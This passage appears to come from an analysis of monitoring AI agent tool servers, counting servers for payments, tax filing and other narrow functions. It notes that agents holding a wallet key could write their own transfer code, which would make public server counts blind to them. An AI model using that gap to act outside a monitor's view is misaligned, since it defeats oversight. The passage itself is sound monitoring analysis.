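Counts of narrow, high-stakes functions may stay useful for longer. As Stein points out, a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks. Developers also have good reason to prefer published, tested code for payments, because a mistake in a script an agent has just written could empty an account.

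Public counts may become unreliable sooner for cryptocurrency than for card payments, even though the monitor found so many cryptocurrency servers. An agent with a code interpreter and a wallet's private key can send a transfer itself, and no bank can refuse it. Card payments usually go through a company such as Stripe, which has a record of the account and credential even if the agent wrote the code.

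For narrow functions, the first working server is probably more informative than later growth. The servers that raised the payment total from 1,200 to 1,578 may have added no new way to pay. By contrast, Stein found servers for filing taxes, navigating drones, drafting legal documents and managing medication, but no tools that authorise prescriptions, so the first one to do so would be important news. A monitor could list narrow functions, watch for the first server that performs each one, and then check whether it runs and who can use it.

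These alerts can raise concern but not remove it. A jump in the number of payment servers could justify an inquiry, but a fall would be a poor reason to end one, because agents might have started writing their own payment code.
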